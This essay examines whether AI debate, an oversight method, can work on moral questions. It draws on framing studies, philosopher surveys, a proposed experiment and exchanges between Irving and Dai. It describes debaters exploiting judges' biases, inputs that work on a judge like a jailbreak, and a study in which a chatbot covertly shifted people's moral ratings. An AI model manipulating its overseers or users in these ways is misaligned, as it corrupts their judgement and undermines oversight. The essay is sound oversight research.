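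Wording mattered even more than order. In one case, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200, and a riskier one has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the riskier option when they read how many people would "die", and 32% chose it when they read how many would "be saved". One objection is that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, so the two descriptions would not be equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, readers should have kept following the wording in the second case they saw, but their choices moved closer to an even split.

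These results don't show that philosophers' considered positions are worthless. The participants gave quick answers to short descriptions. In 2012, the order of the cases affected whether philosophers accepted a general principle about harming one person as a means of saving others, but in 2015 it had no significant effect. Later experiments have confirmed that order affects judgments about specific cases, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous.

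An experimenter could reduce order effects by giving the cases to many philosophers in different orders and averaging their answers. Disagreement among the philosophers is harder to remove. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report answers from 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those they invited.

| Question | Answers accepted or leaned towards |
|---|---|
| Is it permissible to eat animals or animal products in ordinary circumstances? | Both 48%, animal products only 27%, neither 18%, other 10% |
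| Should one push the man off the footbridge? | No 56%, yes 22%, other 22% |
| Should one switch the trolley to the side track? | Yes 63%, no 13%, other 23% |
| Which ethical theory is right? (more than one answer possible) | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, other 18% |

Specialists are no closer to agreement on eating animals. Among philosophers who work on theories of right and wrong, 49% favoured vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 45% of all respondents. Bourget and Chalmers don't present the results as a guide to the truth, because they are unsure whether philosophy tends to converge on it.

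Choosing one philosopher's answers would make the answer key consistent but would not settle which philosopher is right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes the same problem with MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one medical ethicist's verdicts on cases. The program could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it approximated what its trainer would have advised.

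A key that is often wrong also hides real improvement. Let k be the share of questions on which the key is right and a the share on which the judge is right. If each question has two possible answers and the judge and the key make their mistakes independently, then:

share of verdicts that match the key = k × a + (1 − k) × (1 − a)

Suppose the answer key is a majority vote of philosophers that is right on 60% of contested questions, and debate raises judges' true accuracy from 60% to 90%. The share of verdicts that match the key rises only from 52% to 58%. The measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 2k − 1, where k is the key's accuracy, so here it is a fifth of the true gain. If k is 50%, the measured gain disappears, and below that a real gain looks like a loss. Nobody knows k for moral questions, so an experimenter couldn't correct for it.

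### What to measure instead

Judges' agreement with experts is one possible substitute for an answer key. It measures how closely they follow the majority opinion of a profession at a particular time. A persuasive debater could raise the score by telling the judge what most philosophers think, or by using arguments currently popular among them, whether or not those arguments are sound.

Another option is to write a moral argument with a mistake in it and see whether judges notice. For example, the argument could be that it is wrong to cause an animal needless pain, this animal felt no pain, and so it was not wrong to kill and eat it. The conclusion doesn't follow, because killing an animal could be wrong for some other reason. A judge who points this out is correct whether or not eating animals is wrong, so the experimenter has a real answer key for scoring how well judges detect bad reasoning.

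A debater can avoid that mistake without getting closer to the truth by adding the premise that causing pain is the *only* way to wrong an animal. The argument is then valid, but people who think it wrong to end a good life early will reject the premise. A model trained on this score would learn to write valid arguments for whichever side it was assigned. A debater attacking the argument could also gain votes by confidently alleging mistakes that aren't there, so a fair test needs as many good arguments as bad ones.

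Experimenters could also recruit judges with opposed views and see whether they agree more after a debate. If most people on both sides of the question about eating animals gave the same answer afterwards, their starting opinions could not explain the agreement. This test would have helped interpret the 2025 debates, where the judge's consistent verdicts might have come from good arguments or from its own prior view.

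But a persuader can make people's views converge without knowing the answer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. A chatbot then discussed some of the acts with them. The participants did not know that it had been instructed to lower any rating above 5 and raise any below 5.

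Among the 26 people who gave both low and high ratings, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. The gap shrank from 4.3 points to 2.7, although the chatbot had no information about which ratings were right. The same people gave the low and high ratings, to different acts, but the same instructions would presumably also bring two people with opposed views closer together. Ratings far from the middle tend to move towards it on a second attempt anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation.

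In a debate, an opponent would resist this sort of pressure, but a debater could still win over both groups by exploiting a weakness they share, such as a preference for professional-sounding jargon.

Stability after further reflection measures how long a verdict lasts and whether the judge still accepts it after thinking again. It is an easy-to-measure approximation of the verdict a person would reach with unlimited time and knowledge. In the chatbot experiment, the average ratings two weeks later were 4.7 and 7.0, so the shifts had lasted. But the chatbot had chosen its direction based only on the participant's first rating, so the fact that the shifts lasted doesn't show that the new ratings were better. A debater could make a verdict last by giving the judge a memorable slogan or by preparing the judge to dismiss later objections. A verdict that fades may still be right, because people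 can forget good arguments too.

The remaining option is to give judges related cases and check whether they treat like cases alike, which can expose some mistakes without an answer key. If a judge accepts a programme when told that 200 of 800 people will be saved, but rejects it when told that 600 will die, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, provided the judge reads both numbers as exact. The same is true if a judge's verdict changes when identical speeches are given in a different order.

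For most moral cases, however, people disagree about which differences matter. Someone who approves of switching the trolley but not of pushing the stranger may be inconsistent, or may have correctly seen a moral difference between them. A debater could raise the consistency score by persuading the judge of a simple rule. "Always save the greater number" requires both actions and "never kill anyone" forbids both, so a judge who followed either rule would be consistent. The order of the cases can also raise the score. Far more of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants rated pushing and switching alike when they read the pushing case first, without hearing any argument for doing so.

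### A possible experiment

Of these substitutes, only planted flaws provide an answer key that doesn't depend on anyone's moral opinion. An experiment using planted flaws could recruit ordinary people online, as the technology study did, and would need only a few hundred more participants.

The experimenters would first write 60 short arguments about contested moral questions, with equal numbers for each side. Each argument would have a valid version and a version with one step changed so that the conclusion no longer follows. Logicians who don't know which version is which would check them all, and the experimenters would discard any argument the logicians disagreed about. They would also run a small pilot and remove the arguments that nearly everyone gets right.

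Judges would answer one question: does the conclusion follow from the premises? In the debates, one model would claim that a particular step fails and the other would defend the argument. Neither would know which version it had. Half of the arguments would be valid, so a judge who always believed the critic would be right only half the time. The experimenters would randomly assign each judge to one of four conditions:

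| Condition | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Argument only | The argument |
| Consultancy | The argument and one model's case for a randomly assigned verdict |
| Debate | The argument and a debate with rebuttals |
| Debate with selected drafts | The same, with each speech chosen from 16 drafts for persuasiveness |

The consultant would have as many words as the two debaters together. The planned experiment would compare debate to the argument alone, debate to consultancy, and the two kinds of debate to each other.

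For two conditions with accuracy p₁ and p₂, the number of judgements needed in each is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ depends on how much risk of a false positive the experimenters accept, and z₂ on how likely they want to be to detect a real difference. Dividing a 5% risk among three comparisons gives z₁ = 2.39, and an 80% chance of detection gives z₂ = 0.84. Suppose that accuracy is 60% with the argument alone and 70% with debate. A ten-point gain is about what Carro and colleagues found across all the people who judged their technology debates. Then:

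n = 3.23² × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 470

This assumes that the judgements are independent. If each person judges four arguments, some people will do better than others on all four, so four answers from one person give less information than four answers from different people. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of judgements per person and r is the correlation between them. With m = 4 and an assumed r of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3. Each condition then needs about 611 judgements, or 153 people, and the whole experiment needs 612 people. Carro and colleagues kept about 73% of the people they recruited, so at that rate the experimenters would need to recruit about 830.

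A sample of this size would probably be too small to compare ordinary and selected drafts. Choosing among drafts made no clear difference to human judges in Khan and colleagues' reading experiment, so any effect here is likely to be well under ten points. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,660 judgements per condition before the correction. The experimenters could save money by running the first three conditions and adding the fourth only if debate helps.

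Judges should also say beforehand what they think of each argument's conclusion. The experimenters could then give each judge two arguments for conclusions they accept and two for conclusions they reject, and see whether judges overlook flaws in arguments whose conclusions they accept. This would test for the belief bias that Irving and colleagues worried about in 2018. Testing whether debate reduces this bias would take about four times as many judges as measuring debate's overall effect, if both effects were ten points.

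After the verdict, judges would answer the moral question again. A flaw in one argument for eating animals is a reason to give that argument less weight, but it doesn't show that eating animals is wrong. If judges swung sharply to the other side whenever a debater exposed a flaw, debate would have improved their logic but also given them a new bad reason for reaching a moral conclusion.

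## Arguments for and against carrying the results over to philosophy

The results on reading questions would carry over to moral and philosophical questions if four claims were true:

1. The debater on the correct side has an advantage.
2. The advantage grows as debaters become more skilled.
3. Judges can recognise a good refutation.
4. The first three claims hold even when neither side can quote decisive evidence.

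The reading experiments support the first two claims, at least for model judges, but the model judge did worse without quotes. No comparable experiment on philosophy seems to exist, so the case for carrying the results over depends mostly on argument. One way to assess that case is to follow a single philosophical debate to its end.

### A debate about creating a happy life

In an invented debate, two debaters disagree about whether it is good in itself to create an extra happy life. A couple could have a child who would be happy and whose existence would make no difference to anyone else. The yes side claims that the world would be better with the child in it, and the no side claims that it would be neither better nor worse. The judge is thoughtful but has never studied the question. The debaters' arguments are standard in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes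 with different people or different numbers of people in them.

The no side first argues that if the couple stay childless, nobody misses out, because the child never exists. The yes side replies that this assumes one outcome is better than another only if somebody would be worse off in the other, and it offers a counterexample. A woman who conceives now will have a child with a painful illness, whose life is still just worth living. If she waits two months, she will have a different, healthy child. Most people think it would be better to wait. But if she doesn't, nobody is worse off, since the healthy child never exists and the ill child would not otherwise have lived. The judge can check that this case conflicts with the premise, but the belief that waiting is better is an intuition. The no side can reject it, or keep it and apply the premise only when the choice affects how many people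 exist.

The yes side then attacks the claim that the extra life makes the world neither better nor worse. It describes three outcomes:

- A: the couple have no child.
- B: they have a child with a good life.
- C: they have the same child with an even better life.

If "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", then A is as good as both B and C, so B is as good as C. But C is better than B, because it is better for the child and the same for everyone else. To follow this argument, the judge needs only the rule that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

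The no side can reply that "neither better nor worse" may mean either "equal" or "not comparable". A career in law may be neither better nor worse than a career in music, yet a small pay rise doesn't make law the better choice. If the careers had been exactly equal, any improvement would have made law better. The no side can therefore say without contradiction that music isn't comparable with law at either salary, although law is better at the higher one. The judge can check the logic of the argument against the no side, but that argument rules out only the version of the no side's view that treats the options as equal.

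Next, the yes side points out that nearly everyone thinks creating a life of pure suffering is bad in itself, and concludes that creating a happy one must be good. This follows only if happiness in a new life counts in its favour just as suffering counts against it. The yes side can add that premise, but it is very close to what the two sides disagree about. The no side observes that a miserable person can complain about having been created, while nobody can complain about never having existed. The yes side observes that a happy person can be glad to exist. Both observations are true, but neither settles whether the premise is correct, so the judge has only intuition to go on.

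Finally, the no side argues that the yes view has an absurd consequence. Ten billion people with wonderful lives, scored at 100 each, total 1,000 billion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, scored at 1 each, total 2,000 billion. If every happy life adds value, the second world is better, which Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The yes side replies that each further life might add less than the one before, just as the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1. The judge can check that the repugnant conclusion no longer follows. But the value of a new child then depends on how many other people exist, even in places the child will never hear of, and whether that is acceptable is again a matter of intuition.

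### What an opponent can expose

The debaters found an ambiguous phrase and several hidden premises without quoting anything. They also didn't need to ask the judge to trust them, unlike the debaters in Carro and colleagues' technology study, who did so when they disputed the history of supersonic flight. Nobody can lie about the couple and their child in this way, because the only facts of the case are those in its description.

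An opponent matters here for the same reason as in the reading experiments. A consultant arguing for the yes side could present the contradiction between A, B and C without mentioning incomparability. The judge would probably think the contradiction refuted the no view, because few people would think of incomparability on their own. The no debater loses votes by leaving the argument unanswered, so it has a reason to look for that reply and explain it.

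This supports the third and fourth claims for one kind of mistake, a faulty inference. It supports the first claim less strongly, because both sides lost arguments in the debate. The correct side gains overall only if the wrong side depends more on arguments that an opponent can refute.

Any argument for a false conclusion must contain an invalid step or a false premise, so if there is a correct answer, the debater defending it always has something to attack. In the 2018 prime-counting game, the attack leads to a number that the judge can test. But a philosophical argument may depend on a false premise that almost everyone finds obviously true, so the honest debater can identify the mistake and still lose.

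A simple model shows how much depends on these endings. Let s be the share of debates that turn on a mistake the judge can check, p the share of those that the correct side wins, and q the share it wins of the rest. Then:

judge accuracy = s × p + (1 − s) × q

Suppose checkable mistakes decide 40% of debates and the correct side wins 90% of those. If the correct side wins half of the remaining debates, overall accuracy is 66%. If most judges share a mistaken intuition, so that the correct side wins only 30% of the remaining debates, overall accuracy is 54%.

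More skilled debaters could make this worse. A very good "no" debater would have said "not comparable" from the start, and the contradiction would never have come up. If skill on both sides reduces s from 40% to 10%, accuracy in the second example falls to 36%. But skill could also raise s, since a better debater can find conflicts between a wrong view and beliefs the judge will not give up. The second claim holds only if the correct side in philosophy has more good material that skilled debaters can find, as it probably did in the stories.

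Current models may not be able to sustain a debate long enough to test this. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, one of the three researchers who proposed debate in 2018, said that models manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy declines. People can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. The arguments about the happy child need only a few linked replies each, but a philosopher would consider them just the start of a debate.

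### When the last step is an intuition

Once only an intuition is left, the debaters can compete over how to describe the case. The yes side asks the judge to picture the child's tenth birthday, while the no side asks her to picture the couple at home ten years later and say who is missing out. Both descriptions fit the case, so a rule against false statements would allow them. But they may well lead to different verdicts, since even philosophers changed their choices when Schwitzgebel and Cushman replaced "saved" with "die".

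A rule against vivid descriptions couldn't remove framing altogether. "The couple decline to create a happy life" and "the couple have no child" contain no vivid detail, but they favour different conclusions. The debaters also choose which case to present first. If the more persuasive framing favours the wrong side, a skilled debater on that side will find it.

Using more judges would reduce the effect of individual quirks, but not of an intuition that nearly everyone shares. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely on the same distinction in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They set out what a developer would have to prove about a model trained by debate to make a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They expect judges' random errors to cancel out during training but worry about systematic ones, such as those caused by arguments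 that exploit human biases or emotions. They suggest letting debaters block the types of claim that people are likely to get wrong.

If blocking prevented both sides in the happy-life debate from appealing to intuitions about people who might never exist, the judge would still learn that A, B and C cannot all be equally good if the child fares better in C than in B, but would have almost no basis for choosing between yes and no. Buhl and colleagues avoid this problem in the most detailed plan for using debate. They limit their system to research questions about AI and exclude questions that involve value judgements, so their plan does not assume that debate works on moral questions.

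Evolution is one reason to expect shared errors. Natural selection may have given people certain moral intuitions because those intuitions helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. Philosophers call arguments of this kind evolutionary debunking arguments. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, examines what they imply for building AI systems with good values.

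Either debater could use such an argument. The no side could say that a species which had to reproduce would come to value new children. The yes side could say that evolution favoured concern for living relatives and gave people no reason to care about merely possible ones. Both stories are easy to tell but hard to test. If the judge believes both, she should trust neither intuition, which is reasonable but doesn't help her choose. If she believes only the better-told story, the debaters are still competing over framing, but on a new topic.

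### The human as an unreliable source of answers

Framing and shared intuitions cause systematic errors in human judgement. Irving (2025) asked in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* whether a debate could still work when judges make such errors.

He starts with a large imaginary computation that breaks a question into smaller ones and puts some of these to a person. Running all of it would give a safe answer but take too many resources, so debate serves as a shortcut. He treats the person as a function H that takes a question x and returns a probability for each possible answer, because people don't always answer the same question in the same way. Repeating a question reduces random error but not systematic error.

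Irving therefore assumes that errors are limited in number but that nobody knows where they are. If μ is a distribution of questions, meaning a description of how often each kind comes up, the assumption is:

probability that H is wrong about a question drawn from μ ≤ ε

If ε is 0.01, people are wrong about no more than 1% of questions, weighted by how often they come up.

He then lets one debater change some of the person's answers. Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to defeat it. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ as unreliable. Whenever the person is asked a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives that many errors.

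The rule would usually be too large to write down. Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking it about each question separately, resetting it every time. Sampling questions from μ would show whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff would need to have thought through much of the debate in advance.

The protocol is very cautious when applied to the happy-life debate, and would leave the main question open. Suppose ε is 1%, and one in every 10,000 questions people ordinarily face is about creating new people. Bob can mark every such question and still have 99% of his allowance left. Alice then can't win with any argument that depends on an intuition about creating people, whether she is defending yes or no. She can still establish that the three outcomes are not all equally good, because that requires only logic and the ordinary judgement that a better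 life for the same child is better.

Irving saw a related danger in the choice of μ. People may be reliable on the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions that fall almost entirely within the unreliable 1%. Measuring errors on the questions that debates produce would stop Bob from rejecting them all. But in philosophy, this would mean assuming that people are right about 99% of hard questions on topics such as creating new people, which is difficult to believe.

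Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory and the nature of philosophy, asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many of the relevant questions have no known answers. Irving replied that in some cases larger teams with more expertise and time give more accurate answers, and comparing these with ordinary judgements would provide some information about ε. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the task they care about, then lower it slightly.

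The first reply works when extra effort brings people closer to the truth. Philosophers have put a great deal of effort into the ethics of eating animals and still disagree. The second reply sets ε by how much caution a developer can tolerate, which need not be related to how often people are wrong. Irving himself said this option "isn't amazing".

Dai also offered an analogy in which a perfect oracle replaces the human and can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. In a debate about one program, only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant, so Bob can rewrite all the relevant ones. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Philosophical questions seem to fit this pattern well, because each depends on a small group of unusual judgements. Irving's reply did not address the analogy.

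Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, thought the model of human error was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a predictable direction. If so, debaters can increase ε by choosing how to word a question, which means ε is not a fixed property of judges.

### Slow philosophy and imperfect theories

Dai raised a broader objection in a discussion of the safety case. He argued that AI systems may present people with questions unlike any they have considered before, possibly while the debaters are still in training. People seem to cope with such questions through philosophical reasoning, which is very slow. A judge who has to answer within an hour may give a confused answer, or a debater may find an unusual input that works on her much as a jailbreak works on a chatbot.

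Irving broadly shared the concern and suggested reducing the number of hard judgements people have to make. People could check a formal specification of part of a subject while the questions are still familiar to them. Later debates could rely on that specification, leaving people less to judge. In population ethics, for instance, judges might approve a rule for comparing outcomes that contain the same people, and debaters could then treat its results as settled.

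Dai answered that philosophy is too slow for anyone to become confident in such a specification quickly, and that proposed formal solutions have often looked good until people examined them more closely. His examples were decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that favours simple explanations. He knew of no formal solution to a philosophical problem that had held up.

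Irving thought that both examples had held up in the way that Newtonian physics has. Newton's laws are wrong at very high speeds but work well over a wide range of conditions. Dai pointed out that, unlike with Newton's laws, nobody can say precisely where the philosophical theories stop working. He also compared building those theories into an AI to having it answer every physics question with Newton's laws, which would be disastrous if an adversary were looking for the cases where the laws fail.

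They also disagreed about how well philosophy corrects its mistakes. Dai worried that it depends too much on its own history, because people who accept a wrong idea are then hard to talk out of it. He thought the long split between analytic and continental philosophy illustrated this. He hoped that humanity could make progress if left alone, but doubted that the process could withstand strong outside pressure. Training a debater to win creates this kind of pressure.

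Irving answered that judges might recognise the limits of an old theory before they can understand its replacement. Physicists noticed where Newton's laws failed long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. A debater could therefore argue that a question lies beyond the range in which people have tested a theory, and the system would decline to answer it. People would get less out of a very capable AI, but they might manage without the missing answers unless they were competing against somebody who had them.

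In the happy-life debate, this would mean arguing that adding up welfare works for comparing outcomes with the same people but that nobody has validated it where the number of people varies. A judge may find that easier to assess than the question itself. But a losing debater could abuse the argument by claiming that almost any moral question lies beyond the tested range, and judges would need a good sense of where that range ends to know when to reject the claim. Neither Irving nor Dai was certain whether these problems would prove serious. Irving put a lower probability on it than Dai did, "but not that low".

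### Research that people cannot easily check

A year later, Irving and three colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described a similar problem in technical research. AI companies may use AI agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that using agents this way could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

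The problem comes from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but their judgement is systematically flawed on the hard-to-supervise ones. One example is deciding how much people can learn from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model about whether a different, more capable model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

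Debate is supposed to break a hard judgement into easier ones, but some of the parts may still be hard judgements on which experts disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think that splitting a task remains useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and call it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. In the happy-life debate, it is much easier to judge whether "neither better nor worse" has two meanings than to answer the original question, but judging whether happiness and suffering count equally in a new life is not obviously easier.

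Bowkis and colleagues are also concerned about how to combine the results of the parts. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if all ten depend on a single assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they would all be misleading if it were, the chance is at least 10%. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and so are the people who review them. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to deal with this.

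Philosophical arguments can be correlated in the same way. The case of the woman who could wait and the argument from lives of suffering both support the yes view, and both depend on comparing how lives would go for people who might never exist. If that comparison is confused, both arguments fail. A judge who counts each side's unrefuted arguments would treat these two as independent and give the yes side too much credit. An opponent could point out the shared assumption, but the judge would still have to decide how much the second argument adds to the first.

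Scientists often correct widely accepted mistakes through further work. Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get a second chance, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system. In moral philosophy, mistakes can go uncorrected for centuries because experiments can't show that a moral theory is false.

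Joe Carlsmith took a more hopeful view of part of the technical problem in a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He argued that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. This optimism doesn't extend to philosophy, which lacks such experiments.

The clearest published response to the 2026 paper comes from Sequent, a research organisation announced in June 2026 whose founders include Irving and Jacob Pfau, who both worked on the paper. In the announcement, the founders accept that mistakes which depend on research taste can be very hard to catch, and say that automated alignment research is possible but may not succeed in time. They plan to combine mathematical theory with experiments, so that each can catch false progress that the other misses. Moral philosophers can use logic as one check, but their nearest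 equivalent to an experiment is a thought experiment, which depends on the intuitions in question.

### If there is no correct answer

All of these arguments assume that the happy-life question has a correct answer, even if people struggle to find it. UK AISI makes the same assumption in *Cognitive Science*, its research agenda on human error, which lists moral blind spots among the flaws of human judges but assumes that people could in theory know the quality of an AI's output.

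Some philosophers deny that moral questions have correct answers. On one version of this view, a person who says it is good to create a happy life is expressing an attitude rather than describing a fact. If these philosophers are right, the first of the four claims fails, because neither debater is on the correct side, and neither skilled debating nor careful judging can make the verdict more accurate.

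A participant in the safety-case discussion distinguished questions that have no answer from questions whose answer takes too many resources to find. The participant expected hard-to-find answers to cause trouble on technical topics before they did in philosophy. Better protocols might help with those. Where there is no answer, the participant thought, people have to deliberate about what they want, weighing their intuitions against one another.

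Debate could still improve that deliberation. A judge who values the happiness of existing people may be wrong about what a policy would do for them, and a debater can correct her without changing her values. Her attitudes may also conflict. If she says that B and C are each exactly as good as having no child, and also that C is better than B, she has to give something up whether or not there are moral facts. Two people who disagree about population policy might discover that they differ only over whether happiness and suffering count equally in a new life, and they would then know what a compromise had to cover.

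On this view, the judge cannot be wrong about a moral fact, but framing is still a problem because a debater can use it to lead her to a verdict she would disown if she knew how she had reached it. For example, a judge who learned that she had answered no only because she pictured the quiet house before the birthday party would probably want to reconsider.

Constructivism holds that moral truths depend on what people would accept if they reasoned well from their own values. A verdict can then be right or wrong for a particular judge. But two judges with different values may reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake, so a majority vote would impose one group's values on the other rather than remove error. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to alignment. In the usual moral parliament, representatives of rival moral views bargain over what to do. Debates could inform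 those representatives about the consequences and hidden assumptions of each proposal, but they could not determine how many seats each view should have.
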